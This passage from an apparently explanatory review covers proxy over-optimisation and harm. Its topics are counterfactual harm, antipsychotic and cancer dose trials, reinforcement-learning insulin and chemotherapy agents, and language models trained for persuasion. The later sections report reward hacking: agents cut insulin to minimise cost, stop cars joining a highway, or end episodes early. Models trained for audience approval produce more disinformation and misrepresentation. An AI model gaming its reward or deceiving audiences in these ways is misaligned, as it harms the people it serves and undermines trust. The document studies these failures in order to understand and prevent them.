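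To see whether the cycle still occurs under *U* − λ*h*, suppose each patient's outcomes on the three options are independent. The expected harm, now counting its size, is as follows.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of strong antibiotics | Harm of weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

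With no treatment as a fixed default, the scores are 3.5 for no treatment, 3.5 − 0.69λ for weak antibiotics and 3.5 − 0.83λ for strong ones. Because a fixed default gives each option a single score, the ranking cannot be circular.

Even if the default moves with each switch, no cycle arises as long as the size of the harm counts. A harm-averse doctor then switches only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the expected harm. Expected utility would have to rise at some step of a cycle and never fall, so the doctor could not return to the starting option. In this example all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so the doctor never switches.

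The cycle therefore isn't an objection to *U* − λ*h*, but the table shows another problem. Whichever option is the default has the lowest harm, so it always scores highest. Two hospitals with the same patients, the same evidence and the same λ would keep giving different treatments if they started with different ones.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which requires a utility for each outcome but no default. They show that changing the utilities can completely change the ranking of treatments, even when the order of outcomes stays the same. Strong antibiotics come first if the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, but last if they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

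### What a trial can establish about harm

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, by Dawid and Senn (2023), gives an example of how to calculate the bounds that a trial puts on harm. In the example, 49% of treated patients recover, compared with 21% of untreated patients. The share who benefit minus the share harmed must equal the difference, 28 percentage points. The share harmed cannot be more than 21%, because the treatment can only prevent recovery in patients who would have recovered without it. The share harmed is therefore between 0 and 21%, and the share who benefit is between 28% and 49%.

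A larger trial would not narrow this range, which is already calculated as if the two recovery rates were known exactly. The range shrinks to a single figure only if everyone in one of the groups has the same outcome, for instance if no untreated patient recovers. Decisions can depend on where the true figure lies in the range. In the tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with no treatment. If each harm counts one and a half times as much as each benefit, strong antibiotics are worth giving if they harm a third of patients, but not if they harm half.

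Extra information about patients can narrow the range. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller propose combining trials with records of what happens when patients choose for themselves. Suppose half of the patients in Dawid and Senn's example would choose the treatment and half would refuse it, and records show that 98% of those who choose it recover, as do 42% of those who refuse it. The trial gives the averages in the last row below, and the two missing figures follow by subtraction.

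| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose the treatment | 98% | 0% |
| Would refuse it | 0% | 42% |
| All patients | 49% | 21% |

Among patients who would refuse the treatment, none recover with it and 42% recover without it. The treatment would therefore harm 42% of that group, or 21% of all patients, which narrows the range of possible harm to its upper end. These numbers were chosen to give an exact answer, and the method works only if the people in the trial and the people in the records come from the same population. Dawid and Senn argue that its conditions will almost never hold in practice.

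### Should harm get extra weight?

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". Dawid and Senn would treat a patient whenever treatment raises the patient's chance of recovery. Any other rule based on the same information leads to fewer recoveries overall, and they find it hard to see how choosing such a rule could be ethical. They also doubt that there is any fact about how a treated patient would have done without treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic.

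Mueller and Pearl think that doctors should also consider how many patients a treatment benefits and how many it harms. By Dawid and Senn's account, they would ideally treat only the people who recover because of the treatment, since treating anyone else is wasteful or harmful. Beckers and colleagues interpret them as favouring a rule that treats patients only if

share who benefit > (1 + λ) × share harmed

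Dawid and Senn's rule is the same rule with λ set to zero, because more people benefit than are harmed exactly when the treatment raises the recovery rate. The practical disagreement is therefore whether to give harm extra weight.

The weight can lead to more deaths. In Dawid and Senn's example, if harm is at its upper limit of 21%, benefit is 49% and the rule withholds treatment once λ is above about 1.33. Withholding it from 100 patients prevents 21 harms but lowers the number of recoveries from 49 to 21. With records like those above, however, doctors could treat only the patients who would choose the treatment, and 70% of all patients would recover. Both sides can support this policy, because a patient's preference is just more information for predicting recovery.

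In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) generalise this point. After examining Mueller and Pearl's examples, they conclude that the two approaches lead to the same decisions wherever the right decision is uncontroversial. In an earlier paper, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), they question whether "first, do no harm" supports giving harm any extra weight. A doctor who withholds a drug that would have killed a patient saves one life, and so does a doctor who gives a drug to a patient who would have died without it. Giving the first decision more credit treats harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions. They add that the usual standard for doctors in medical ethics is due care, which a doctor can meet by picking either of two equally effective treatments, even if some patients would have done better on the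 other.

The case for giving harm extra weight is strongest when the treatments save equally many people, as with the two that each save 80%. Choosing the one that kills nobody who would have lived saves just as many people, and a tiny λ is enough to favour it. A large λ is harder to defend, because the harm it prevents is offset by more deaths from lack of treatment. Anyone who proposes one has to explain why a death that a doctor causes is worse than a death that the doctor could have prevented, and by how much.

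### Harms that both sides count

Much of the over-optimisation claim does not depend on this dispute. When the depot moves from its second schedule to its third, injuries rise from 10 a year to 200. Whatever would have happened to each worker, at least 190 of those injuries would not have occurred under the second schedule. Similarly, if 5% of patients become restless on placebo and 20% do on a drug, at least 15% of patients would be restless on the drug but not on placebo. A trial can establish these minimum figures without assumptions about individual patients, and an objective based on expected utility would count them too.

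Both halves of the claim are therefore testable when an objective leaves a harm out entirely, because researchers can measure and compare the benefit and side effects that each dose adds. The dispute matters for the narrower claim that even an objective that already subtracts harm from benefit leads to extreme harm. That claim depends on the amount of harm that equal benefits cancel out in the average, and trials can usually give only a range for this amount. The reported 90% cut in aripiprazole's harm, with a loss of 2% of its benefit, is an example of this narrower claim.

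## Clinical trials that compared doses

Many trials have measured both benefit and side effects in patients at several doses. Many of these tested antipsychotics, including aripiprazole, the drug that Richens and colleagues modelled.

### How much benefit higher doses add

The curve that Richens and colleagues used came from five aripiprazole trials. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 131 randomised trials with 40,715 participants, including 12 that tested aripiprazole in 3,228 adults. Half of the trials lasted six weeks or less. The paper's method fits a single curve to all the trials of a drug at once, so it can include trials that compared only one dose with placebo, which the older method had to discard.

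The new estimates for aripiprazole are an ED50 of 4.3 mg a day and an ED95 of 10.2 mg. The maximum recommended dose is 30 mg, about three times the ED95. On the 2016 curve, 10.4 mg gave only 80% of the largest benefit, which came at 19.3 mg. If the new ED95 is right, going from 10.2 to 19.3 mg adds at most about 5% to the benefit. That is roughly half a point on the PANSS symptom scale, assuming patients' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

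The new estimate depends on where Furukawa and colleagues put the curve's knots. With knots at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the tested doses, the curve levelled off between 8 and 12 mg. When they moved the knots, the curve kept its general shape, but the plateau dose ranged from 10 to 20 mg. If the plateau were at 20 mg, a dose of 19.3 mg would no longer look higher than necessary.

Other estimates fall near the lower end. Sabe, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia*, put aripiprazole's ED95 at 11 mg for positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, and 11.9 mg for negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal. Lin, Siafis and colleagues (2026), in *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, found that doses above about 12 mg brought no further improvement in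 either kind of symptom. These analyses presumably share many trials with that of Furukawa and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

One analysis, *Dose-Dependent Efficacy of Aripiprazole in Treating Patients With Schizophrenia or Schizoaffective Disorder* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2021), did find a benefit from higher doses. Across seven trials, high doses lowered PANSS scores by 8.3 points more than low doses (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.5). Nearly all of that gain comes from three trials of 30 mg against 20 mg, which lasted four to six months and favoured 30 mg by 10, 21 and 25 points. In the other four trials, the difference was at most two points in either direction. It is hard to believe that the last 10 mg could add 25 points, more than twice the drug's whole advantage over placebo on the 2016 curve. Li and colleagues had no standard deviations for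 the trials by Kane and Potkin, in which 30 mg did slightly worse than 15 and 20 mg, so those trials did not contribute to the 8.3-point estimate.

Furukawa and colleagues left out trials conducted and published only in China, so they probably excluded the three that favoured 30 mg. The trials they included were mostly too short to rule out a benefit that takes months to appear.

Other antipsychotics follow the same pattern less consistently. Risperidone has the best evidence, from 28 trials, and its ED95 is 4.0 mg, compared with a licensed maximum of 16 mg. Olanzapine's benefit levels off at around 10 to 15 mg, and a trial of 10, 20 and 40 mg found similar average benefit at all three doses. But the curves for clozapine and ziprasidone were still rising at the highest doses tested. The clozapine curve comes from a single trial of 48 people, so it may be wrong.

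### Side effects at the same doses

Researchers from the same group in Munich also fitted curves for side effects. Siafis, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Antipsychotic dose, dopamine D2 receptor occupancy and extrapyramidal side-effects*, analysed movement problems such as stiffness, spasms and restlessness in 110 trials. Their main measure was how many patients received medication for these problems. Wu, Siafis and colleagues (2022), in *Antipsychotic-Induced Weight Gain*, analysed body weight in 97 trials. The table shows the results of both papers beside the ED95s of Furukawa and colleagues. An odds ratio is the odds of a side effect on the drug divided by the odds on placebo, so a value of 1 means no added risk.

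| Drug | ED95 (mg a day) | Highest odds ratio for movement problems | Weight gain beyond placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole | 10.2 | 1.57 at 30 mg | 0.97 kg at 30 mg, rising slowly after 10 mg |
| Risperidone | 4.0 | 3.30 at 16 mg | At most 1.82 kg, levels off near 5 mg |
| Haloperidol | 12.4 | 7.56 at 30 mg | 0.73 kg, levels off at 8 mg |
| Olanzapine | 15.7 | 2.73 at 40 mg | 3.62 kg at 40 mg, still rising |
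| Quetiapine | 1,021.5 | 1.11 at 1,200 mg | Peaks at 1.48 kg near 600 mg |

Odds ratios are easier to weigh against benefits when converted into percentages of patients. Siafis and colleagues assume that 5% of patients on placebo have movement problems, and they describe the risperidone curve as a straight line. If this means that the logarithm of the odds rises steadily with the dose, about 6.6% of patients would have these problems at 4 mg and 14.8% at 16 mg. Quadrupling the dose would then increase the share of patients with movement problems caused by the drug about sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.8%, while adding at most about 5% to the benefit.

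The over-optimisation claim predicts this pattern, but only one of risperidone's side effects fits it. The drug's effect on weight levels off at about the same dose as its benefit. *Antipsychotic-induced akathisia*, an analysis of 98 trials, reports a similar result for akathisia, a distressing inability to keep still.

In *Antipsychotic-induced akathisia in adults with acute schizophrenia* (2023), the highest odds ratio for risperidone was 1.76, at only 5.4 mg.

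Raising the dose of aripiprazole adds little harm. By the same arithmetic, movement problems would affect about 5.8% of patients at 10 mg and 7.6% at 30 mg, or about two more in every 100. Siafis and colleagues have low confidence in this curve, and its confidence interval at 30 mg (0.97 to 2.56) includes the possibility of no effect. Patients on 30 mg gained just under a kilogram more than patients on placebo, mostly over about four weeks. Tripling the dose would be pointless for the average patient, but the result would not be "extreme harm".

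Lurasidone's benefit curve bends at 50 to 70 mg and then rises slowly, so its estimated ED95 is 207.5 mg, above the licensed maximum of 160 mg. At 240 mg the odds ratio for akathisia was 11.92. If 5% of patients on placebo had akathisia, 39% would have it at that dose. So a system told to reach 95% of the largest benefit, which sounds like a moderate target, could choose a dose that no regulator has approved. Part of the problem is statistical. Furukawa and colleagues warn that their method forces the curve to be a straight line beyond the last knot, which can push the ED95 far too high when trials cover a wide range of doses. The evidence on movement problems at 240 mg also comes from a single trial, in patients whom other treatments had failed to help.

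#### Patients who leave trials

The proportion of patients who stop taking a drug because of its side effects is a rough measure of how bad those effects are overall. For aripiprazole, this proportion hardly changes with the dose. In Kane's trial, 9 of 102 patients stopped for this reason at 15 mg and 8 of 102 at 30 mg. In Potkin's, 11 of 101 stopped at 20 mg and 8 of 101 at 30 mg. Li and colleagues pooled five trials and estimated that the risk of stopping because of side effects on high doses was 0.93 times the risk on low doses, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.49. But sleepiness was about twice as common on high doses, affecting 15% of patients compared with 8%.

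The findings differ for people who are already stable and take an antipsychotic to prevent relapse. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, a 2021 analysis by Leucht and colleagues linked doses above the equivalent of 5 mg of risperidone to more patients dropping out because of side effects. As little as 2.5 mg may be enough for patients in remission. But the researchers cautioned that patients on low doses may face a disproportionate risk of relapse if their dose falls further. Where the dose-response curve is steep, a small cut in dose can greatly reduce the benefit.

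### The highest dose that patients can tolerate

Cancer researchers have traditionally chosen doses by how much patients can tolerate, without using a benefit curve. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, a slide presentation by Shah, an oncologist at the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes the usual design. Doctors give a few patients a low dose and watch them for a short time for dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects bad enough to rule out a higher dose. If there are few enough of these, the next patients get a larger dose. Researchers then use the highest dose that passes, called the maximum tolerated dose, in the trial on which approval depends.

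This rule sets a ceiling on harm but doesn't weigh harm against benefit. Below the ceiling, a higher dose always counts as better, so the dose itself serves as the proxy for benefit. That made some sense for older chemotherapy drugs, which kill cells and, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs* (Eglovitch, 2024), were not very specific in what they targeted. Many newer drugs block a single molecule, so their benefit tends to level off as the dose rises.

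The ceiling also leaves out a good deal of harm. A short trial will detect a dangerous drop in blood cells, but mild diarrhoea every day for a year may never count as dose-limiting. Patients often take the newer drugs for much longer than they would take chemotherapy, so this kind of harm matters more.

In 2021 the FDA started Project Optimus to change this practice. According to FDA's *Project Optimus* page, a badly chosen dose can add toxicity without adding benefit, cause side effects that make patients give up a drug that was helping them, and do lasting damage that rules out later treatments. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organisation, dates the FDA's draft guidance on dosage to January 2023 and the final version to August 2024. The final version, FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), covers work that companies do before they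 apply for approval, but not the starting dose for the first trial in people or certain treatments, such as cell therapies and cancer vaccines.

According to Shah's summary of the guidance, companies should use early trials to find a range of promising doses, then preferably compare at least two of them in a randomised trial before choosing one. They should also record milder side effects that make a drug hard to keep taking. Shah's practical reason for doing this before approval is that changing the dose of a drug already on the market takes a long time.

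### Three cancer drugs

Shah's example is trastuzumab deruxtecan, which the DESTINY-Lung02 trial tested in patients with a type of lung cancer. Doctors gave it every three weeks at one of two doses, randomly assigning twice as many patients to the lower one.

| | 5.4 mg per kg | 6.4 mg per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded | 58% of 52 patients | 43% of 28 patients |
| Median length of response | 8.7 months | 5.9 months |
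| Inflammation or scarring of the lungs | 6% of 101 patients | 14% of 50 patients |
| Stopped taking the drug | 8% | 16% |

The higher dose was worse on every measure. These results don't show that the lower dose shrinks more tumours, because the confidence intervals for the two response rates overlap widely (43% to 71% and 25% to 63%). The lung disease comparison is also based on only about six patients against seven. But the FDA found that lung disease rose with patients' exposure to the drug, while tumour response had no clinically significant relation to exposure.

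A system that maximised the response rate in this table, with no harm term, would have picked the lower dose, so this isn't strictly a case of harm left out of an objective. The higher dose would appeal only to someone who assumes that more drug works better, so the remedy here was to measure benefit properly.

The FDA approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib in 2021 at 960 mg a day but required the manufacturer, Amgen, to compare that dose with 240 mg. In the randomised part of the CodeBreaK 100 trial, tumours responded in 33% of 104 patients at 960 mg and 25% of 105 patients at 240 mg. Median survival was 13.0 months at the higher dose and 11.7 at the lower, and the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 5.4 and 5.6 months respectively. Digestive side effects such as diarrhoea were more common at the higher dose.

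Whether the lower dose "lost little" depends on the response rate. With groups of this size, the eight-point difference is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for 240 mg to an advantage of about 20 points for 960 mg. Blood levels are similar across doses from 180 to 960 mg, so most of the extra drug never reaches the tumour, and it can't do much harm elsewhere in the body either. Amgen kept the dose at 960 mg, but someone who gave even modest weight to avoiding diarrhoea, or to not having to swallow four times as much of the drug, could reasonably have chosen 240 mg.

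Lowering the dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, had a drawback. Ponatinib can block arteries, and its manufacturer briefly suspended US sales in 2013 for that reason. The OPTIC trial then compared starting doses of 45, 30 and 15 mg a day in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia who had few other options. It counted a response when the level of the leukaemia's characteristic gene product fell to 1% or less. Patients who reached that level on 45 or 30 mg went down to 15 mg.

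| Starting dose | Response at 12 months | Severe arterial blockages |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mg | 44% | 5 of 94 patients |
| 30 mg | 29% | 5 of 94 patients |
| 15 mg | 23% | 3 of 94 patients |

For every 100 patients, starting at 15 mg instead of 45 mg led to about two fewer severe blockages, a difference that could easily be chance, and 21 fewer responses. Starting at 30 mg led to 15 fewer responses and no fewer severe blockages. Benefit was still rising steeply at these doses, so the flatness condition is not met and the highest starting dose is the easiest to defend. But the trial does not support keeping patients at 45 mg, because those who responded had their dose cut once they reached a target. That is quite different from maximising the response for as long as the patient takes the drug.

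### From dose comparisons to an optimiser

All these results are averages. Furukawa and colleagues describe their typical participant as a man in his thirties or forties with chronic illness, living in a Western country, and they expect the right dose to vary considerably between people. Most of their trials also don't test raising the dose for a patient who has not responded. A dose beyond the average plateau may help some patients and harm others. Comparing groups cannot identify which patients would be helped or harmed, as the dispute over counterfactual harm showed. In DESTINY-Lung02, if we ignore chance, at least 8% of patients on the higher dose developed lung disease that they would have avoided on the lower one.

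Researchers and companies chose all of these doses, not an automated system, and they had reasons to stay within a range that patients could bear. The curves can only suggest what a maximiser would do with the same data. For aripiprazole, it would probably stop somewhere on the plateau, and the added harm would be modest. For ziprasidone, the estimated benefit was still rising at 320 mg, twice the licensed maximum, so a system with no harm term would choose at least 320 mg. The odds ratio for movement problems at that dose is 3.06. But 160 mg gives well under 95% of the estimated maximum benefit, so the larger dose would also bring a substantial improvement if the curve is right. Furukawa and colleagues have low confidence in the curve, and a maximiser that ignored that uncertainty would rely most heavily on the part with the least data.

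## Simulated agents that choose doses

Software can also choose doses. Researchers train it on simulated patients with reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the patient's condition, such as tumour size or blood glucose, and gives a dose. The simulator calculates the patient's response, and a formula converts that response into a number, the reward. Over thousands of simulated treatments, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing a dose in each condition, to increase the total reward. The algorithm doesn't adjust the policy for side effects that don't affect the reward.

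In a simulation, researchers can strengthen the optimiser, for example with a larger neural network or longer training, and see how it affects simulated patients without hurting anyone. They can also treat the same simulated patient in two ways and compare the outcomes, a counterfactual comparison that is impossible in a trial.

### Chemotherapy with and without a penalty on doses

An early example comes from the MIT Media Lab, where Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen Selection*, trained agents to treat 50 simulated patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of slow-growing brain tumour. With the drug temozolomide, the agent could give or withhold one standard dose a month for 30 months. Its monthly reward was

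shrinkage in tumour diameter − penalty × dose

and at the end it received a further 10 points for each unit of total shrinkage. The penalty was 0, 1 or 5. Pratik Shah told MIT News that the team wanted to shrink tumours without toxicity that leads to "overwhelming sickness".

The table shows the results when the agent had to give all 50 patients the same schedule.

| Penalty per dose | Doses out of 30 | Average shrinkage |
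|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 62.2% |
| 1 (small) | 9 | 54.1% |
| 5 (large) | 5 | 46.3% |

Going from 9 doses to 29 more than triples the amount of drug and adds 15% to the shrinkage. This supports the benefit half of the claim fairly well, although someone with a brain tumour might not consider the extra shrinkage small. The experiment can't test the harm half, because the simulator outputs only tumour size and doesn't model illness caused by the drug. The penalty is only the designers' guess at how bad a dose is.

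The agent without a penalty also used no more drug than doctors do. The standard schedule, which Yauney and Shah copied from a real trial, gives all 30 doses and shrinks tumours by the same 62.2%. Although the reward did not limit the harm, the agent could not exceed one standard dose a month, and this cap did limit it.

The results were different for PCV, a more toxic combination of three drugs with a maximum of six doses. On a common schedule, the agent gave six doses when there was no penalty, four with a small penalty and three with a large one. Average shrinkage was 19.3%, 13.3% and 8.1% respectively. Six doses produced more than twice the shrinkage of three, so the extra doses added considerable benefit.

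A large penalty can also cause harm. In one temozolomide experiment, the agent could treat each patient separately and choose weaker doses. With the large penalty, tumours shrank by an average of 7.2%, compared with 60.5% on the standard schedule. In the experiment in the table, one patient's tumour grew by 6% under the large penalty, but the standard schedule would have shrunk it by 70%. If standard treatment is the default action, that difference is counterfactual harm, which the simulator measures directly.

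Yauney and Shah also limited each patient to a third of the standard number of doses. With 10 doses of temozolomide on a common schedule, the agent shrank tumours by 39.9% on average. The nine-dose schedule in the table would have met this limit and done much better, so the agent failed to find the best schedule. It gave most of its doses in the first 10 months, whereas the nine-dose schedule spread them over more than two years. Trained agents can be much weaker optimisers than the ones in the theorems. With a limit of two doses of PCV, the tumours of all 50 patients grew, though the standard schedule would have shrunk them all.

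### Insulin, health and money

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much insulin makes glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it dangerously high, so there is harm on both sides of the right dose. One measure of this harm is the Magni risk function, which *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as

risk = 10 × (*c*<sub>0</sub> × (ln(*G*)<sup>*c*<sub>1</sub></sup> − *c*<sub>2</sub>))²

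where *G* is blood glucose and the other letters are constants. Risk is zero at one glucose level and rises on either side of it, more steeply for low glucose.

Pan and colleagues trained insulin agents on an extended version of an FDA-approved simulator. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The proxy reward measured only the patient's health risk. The true reward was the expected cost of insulin and of hospital visits for low glucose, because some patients may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

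Larger neural networks reduced the risk of low glucose further, but they gave more insulin and the total cost rose. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. For the total to rise at those prices, the larger networks must have used more than 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit they prevented. Many patients would pay that to avoid an emergency visit, so the higher cost is a weak example of harm.

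The true reward fell gradually as the insulin agents' networks grew. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards, and for four of them, all in simulations of traffic or an epidemic, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size. A developer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of the fall. In one of these four cases, larger networks learned to raise the average speed of traffic by stopping cars from joining a highway.

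In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same insulin simulator but swapped the two rewards, so that the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health, measured as negative health risk. They compared the agent that minimised cost with a reference policy, a network that imitates a standard automatic insulin controller. Total health risk was 72,600 under the reference policy and 599,000 under the agent, about eight times as high.

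The harm came from too little insulin. In one example, an agent usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy. But it chose a dose every five minutes for thousands of steps, so the small cuts added up, and its patient's typical glucose level was far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues plot the improvement in the proxy but don't state how much money the agent saved. A patient who needs 40 units a day uses $256 worth of insulin in a 20-day simulated run, so withholding it could save at most about $256 on insulin. Fewer hospital visits for low glucose could add to the savings. The claim of harm is well supported, but it's uncertain how small the benefit was.

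*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a similar cost-based reward in more detail. It penalises one unit of insulin about 2.5 times as much as one time step of dangerously low glucose. If a step lasts five minutes and insulin costs $0.32 a unit, the penalty for five minutes of dangerously low glucose is equivalent to about 13 cents, which is too little for the harm. The reward has no penalty for high glucose, so an agent could get the best possible score by giving no insulin at all, which would eventually kill a person with type 1 diabetes.

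### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers usually pick a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable. They measure the distance by χ² divergence, which compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. This divergence grows very quickly when the agent often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

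Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²) / *r*

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations of that reward. If *r* is 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward is certain to improve as long as √χ² is below about 2.3. The guarantee covers only agents that stay within situations and actions that the reference policy sometimes produces.

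In the insulin experiment, the agent minimised cost plus a coefficient times √χ². The table shows the median health risk over five training runs.

| Policy | Health risk (thousands) | Change from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 72.6 | |
| Minimises cost alone | 599.0 | +725% |
| Cost, coefficient 0.0005 | 164.0 | +126% |
| Cost, coefficient 0.001 | 127.0 | +75% |
| Cost, coefficient 0.0025 | 93.3 | +29% |
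| Cost, coefficient 0.005 | 55.2 | −24% |
| Cost, coefficient 0.01 | 47.6 | −34% |
| Cost, coefficient 0.025 | 50.9 | −30% |
| Cost, coefficient 0.05 | 113.3 | +56% |
| Minimises health risk itself | 43.4 | −40% |

With the best coefficient, an agent trained to minimise cost, with no measure of health in its reward, achieved 86% of the health improvement of an agent trained directly on health risk. But only three of the seven coefficients improved on the reference policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found the best one by checking the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't do this when they don't know the true reward.

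Liu and colleagues instead train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Designers still have to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They also found that some agents trained by the earlier method still entered situations that the reference policy never reached, where the guarantee doesn't apply. They saw no such cases in the insulin simulation but warn that their detector may have missed rare ones.

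What the penalty compares also matters. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only differences in the choice of dose, not in the resulting glucose levels, the best health risk was 73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy. One would expect this if small cuts in each dose can add up to a large change in glucose.

Staying close to a reference policy helped much less in an epidemic simulation, where the agent controls the strictness of a lockdown. Liu and colleagues describe a proxy that counts infections and the strictness of the rules but leaves out one harm, political cost, which has as much weight as infections in the true reward. The true reward was −12.3 for the reference policy, −29.6 for an agent trained on the proxy alone and −10.2 with the best penalty. An agent trained on the true reward reached −2.7, so the penalty achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. The reference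 policy imitated a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, and an agent that stayed close to them could not get near the best result.

### Repairing the reward

If no good reference policy exists, designers can try to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this for the same cost-based insulin reward:

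1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Show a judge pairs of simulated treatments, one by the agent and one by a reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Train a neural network to add a correction to the reward so that it agrees with the judge. The training favours lowering the reward for bad treatments over raising it for good ones.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The correction works as a learned harm term. In the insulin simulation, it led to better health than training on cost while staying close to the reference policy. The reference policy was weak, since it imitated only a handful of the controller's treatments, but the method also worked with a random reference policy, so the reference only has to give the judge a useful contrast with what the agent does.

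These results depend on a simulated judge, whose answers came from the true reward with some random error. A doctor's answers might follow a different standard. The repaired reward was still a proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained insulin agents on it for much longer than they had during the repair, patients' health eventually got worse again. In the traffic and epidemic simulations, longer training did no damage.

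#### Who decides what counts as harm?

Minimising health risk is a faulty proxy in the experiment by Pan and colleagues but the true reward in the one by Laidlaw and colleagues. Researchers know the true reward in a simulation only because they chose it. Someone who cares about both health and money would need to decide how much money a given improvement in health is worth, and no simulator can determine that.

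Even designers who include harm to health give it very different weights. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) subtracts 3 points for each hour of glucose below 70 mg/dL, 2 for each hour above 250, and 1 for each hour between 180 and 250. A reading of 40 counts the same as a reading of 69, although it is far more dangerous. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) subtracts 15,000 points when predicted glucose falls to 39 or below. A penalty that large works almost like a hard limit and pushes the agent towards very cautious doses. It could lead to too little insulin if the reward gives high glucose too little weight.

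If an agent loses points at every step, the simulation also needs a penalty for ending treatment early. Otherwise the agent can lose fewer points by ending the run, which in some simulators happens when the patient's glucose becomes critically low. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the time remaining, so that ending early is always worse than continuing treatment.

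## Experiments on language models trained for approval, sales or engagement

In the dosing simulations, researchers could calculate the harm to a patient with a formula. Harm from a language model, such as a customer buying something because of a false claim, is harder to measure. Researchers have still run comparable experiments, with simulated customers, voters and jurors instead of patients.

A language model writes a reply one small piece at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Training on a score works by trial and error, as it did for the dosing agents. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and developers adjust its parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

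Scores for persuasion or approval are proxies for benefit, because a sale benefits the seller and often the buyer, and a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually got something useful. But neither score includes a term for harm. A false claim lowers the score only if the audience notices that it is false, so the score leaves out any harm that people can't see when they choose or rate a message.

### Moloch's Bargain

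In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person read two messages, wrote thoughts about them and chose one.

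El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. Their own method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member wrote. They measured benefit by having the trained model compete against the untrained one, so a 50% share of choices means no improvement. They measured harm by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag problems such as invented facts. The table shows the results for text feedback, which gained slightly more on average than rejection fine-tuning.

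| Task and model | Share of choices won | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
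| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The paper's abstract describes the Qwen result on social media as a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These percentages are not comparable, because the first is a rise in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. Qwen's share of choices rose from 50% to 57.5%, a relative increase of 15%. Disinformation nearly tripled from a low base, rising 3.1 points, or about 32 posts in 1,024. This is still the paper's clearest case of harm growing faster than benefit, and GPT-4o gave nearly the same figures each of the three times El and Zou ran it.

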